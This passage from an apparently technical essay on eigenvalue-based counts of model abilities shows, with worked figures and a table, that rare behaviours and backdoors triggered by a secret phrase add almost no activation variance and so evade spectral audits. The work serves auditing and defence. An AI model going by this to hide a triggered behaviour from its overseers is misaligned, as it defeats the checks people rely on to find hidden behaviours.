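$$\frac{TN}{T+N}.$$

This is the sampling law for a participation ratio whose true value is infinite. Across 22 benchmarks, the observed value was between 1.5% and 81% of the random value, with a median of 21%. A high percentage could mean that a benchmark tests many separate abilities, or that luck decides many of the answers. Different ways of centring the table changed the ratio by up to a factor of four but did not change the order of the benchmarks, so the measure is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting abilities.

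Public score tables are also missing many scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23.3% of the entries have a score. Computing the table's full spectrum requires estimating the missing scores, and an estimate that assumes a few underlying dimensions will tend to produce a spectrum with a few large eigenvalues.

Counts based on the variance in such tables miss any ability that all the models share equally. If every model on a leaderboard could write working malware equally well, the ability would add no variance, even if a benchmark measured it.

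### A rare behaviour

Activations can at least come from the one model under investigation, but a dangerous behaviour might occur on very few inputs. Take a layer of width 4,096 with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. On one input in 10,000, a behaviour shifts the activations by $10\sigma$ along a fixed direction. This is a very large shift, yet the variance it adds is only

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times (10\sigma)^2 = 0.01\sigma^2.$$

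A component of variance $v$ crosses the detection threshold only when the number of inputs exceeds $m(\sigma^2/v)^2$, which here is $4{,}096 \times 100^2$, or about 41 million. About 4,100 of those inputs would trigger the behaviour. At that sample size the eigenvalue is only level with the noise edge, so a reliable count would require more inputs.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Variance added | Inputs needed | Inputs that trigger it |
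|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.1\sigma^2$ | 410,000 | 410 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.01\sigma^2$ | 41 million | 4,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | $0.0001\sigma^2$ | 410 billion | 410,000 |

Detection would usually be even harder with real activations, because the background is not uniform noise and a small eigenvalue has to stand out from thousands of others from ordinary features.

The difficulty arises because the covariance averages the contribution of an input that triggers the behaviour over the whole sample. An analyst who already knew the direction would notice the first such input, because noise almost never produces a shift of $10\sigma$.

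A behaviour adds nothing to the activation covariance if no input in the sample triggers it. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only after a secret phrase. Ordinary text might never contain that phrase, however much of it is sampled.

A small eigenvalue count is no evidence that a model has few behaviours. The count may be small because the test inputs were too similar, many behaviours share a direction, or some behaviours were too rare to affect it. For the same reasons, a fall in effective rank after further training, like the one Li and colleagues measured during reinforcement learning, does not show that a model has lost any behaviours.

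Auditors gain far more from choosing better inputs than from collecting more of the same kind. If they could raise the share of triggering inputs from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the number of inputs needed in the example would fall from 41 million to about 4,200. But they would need some idea of what triggers the behaviour, which they are unlikely to get from a spectrum computed from ordinary inputs.
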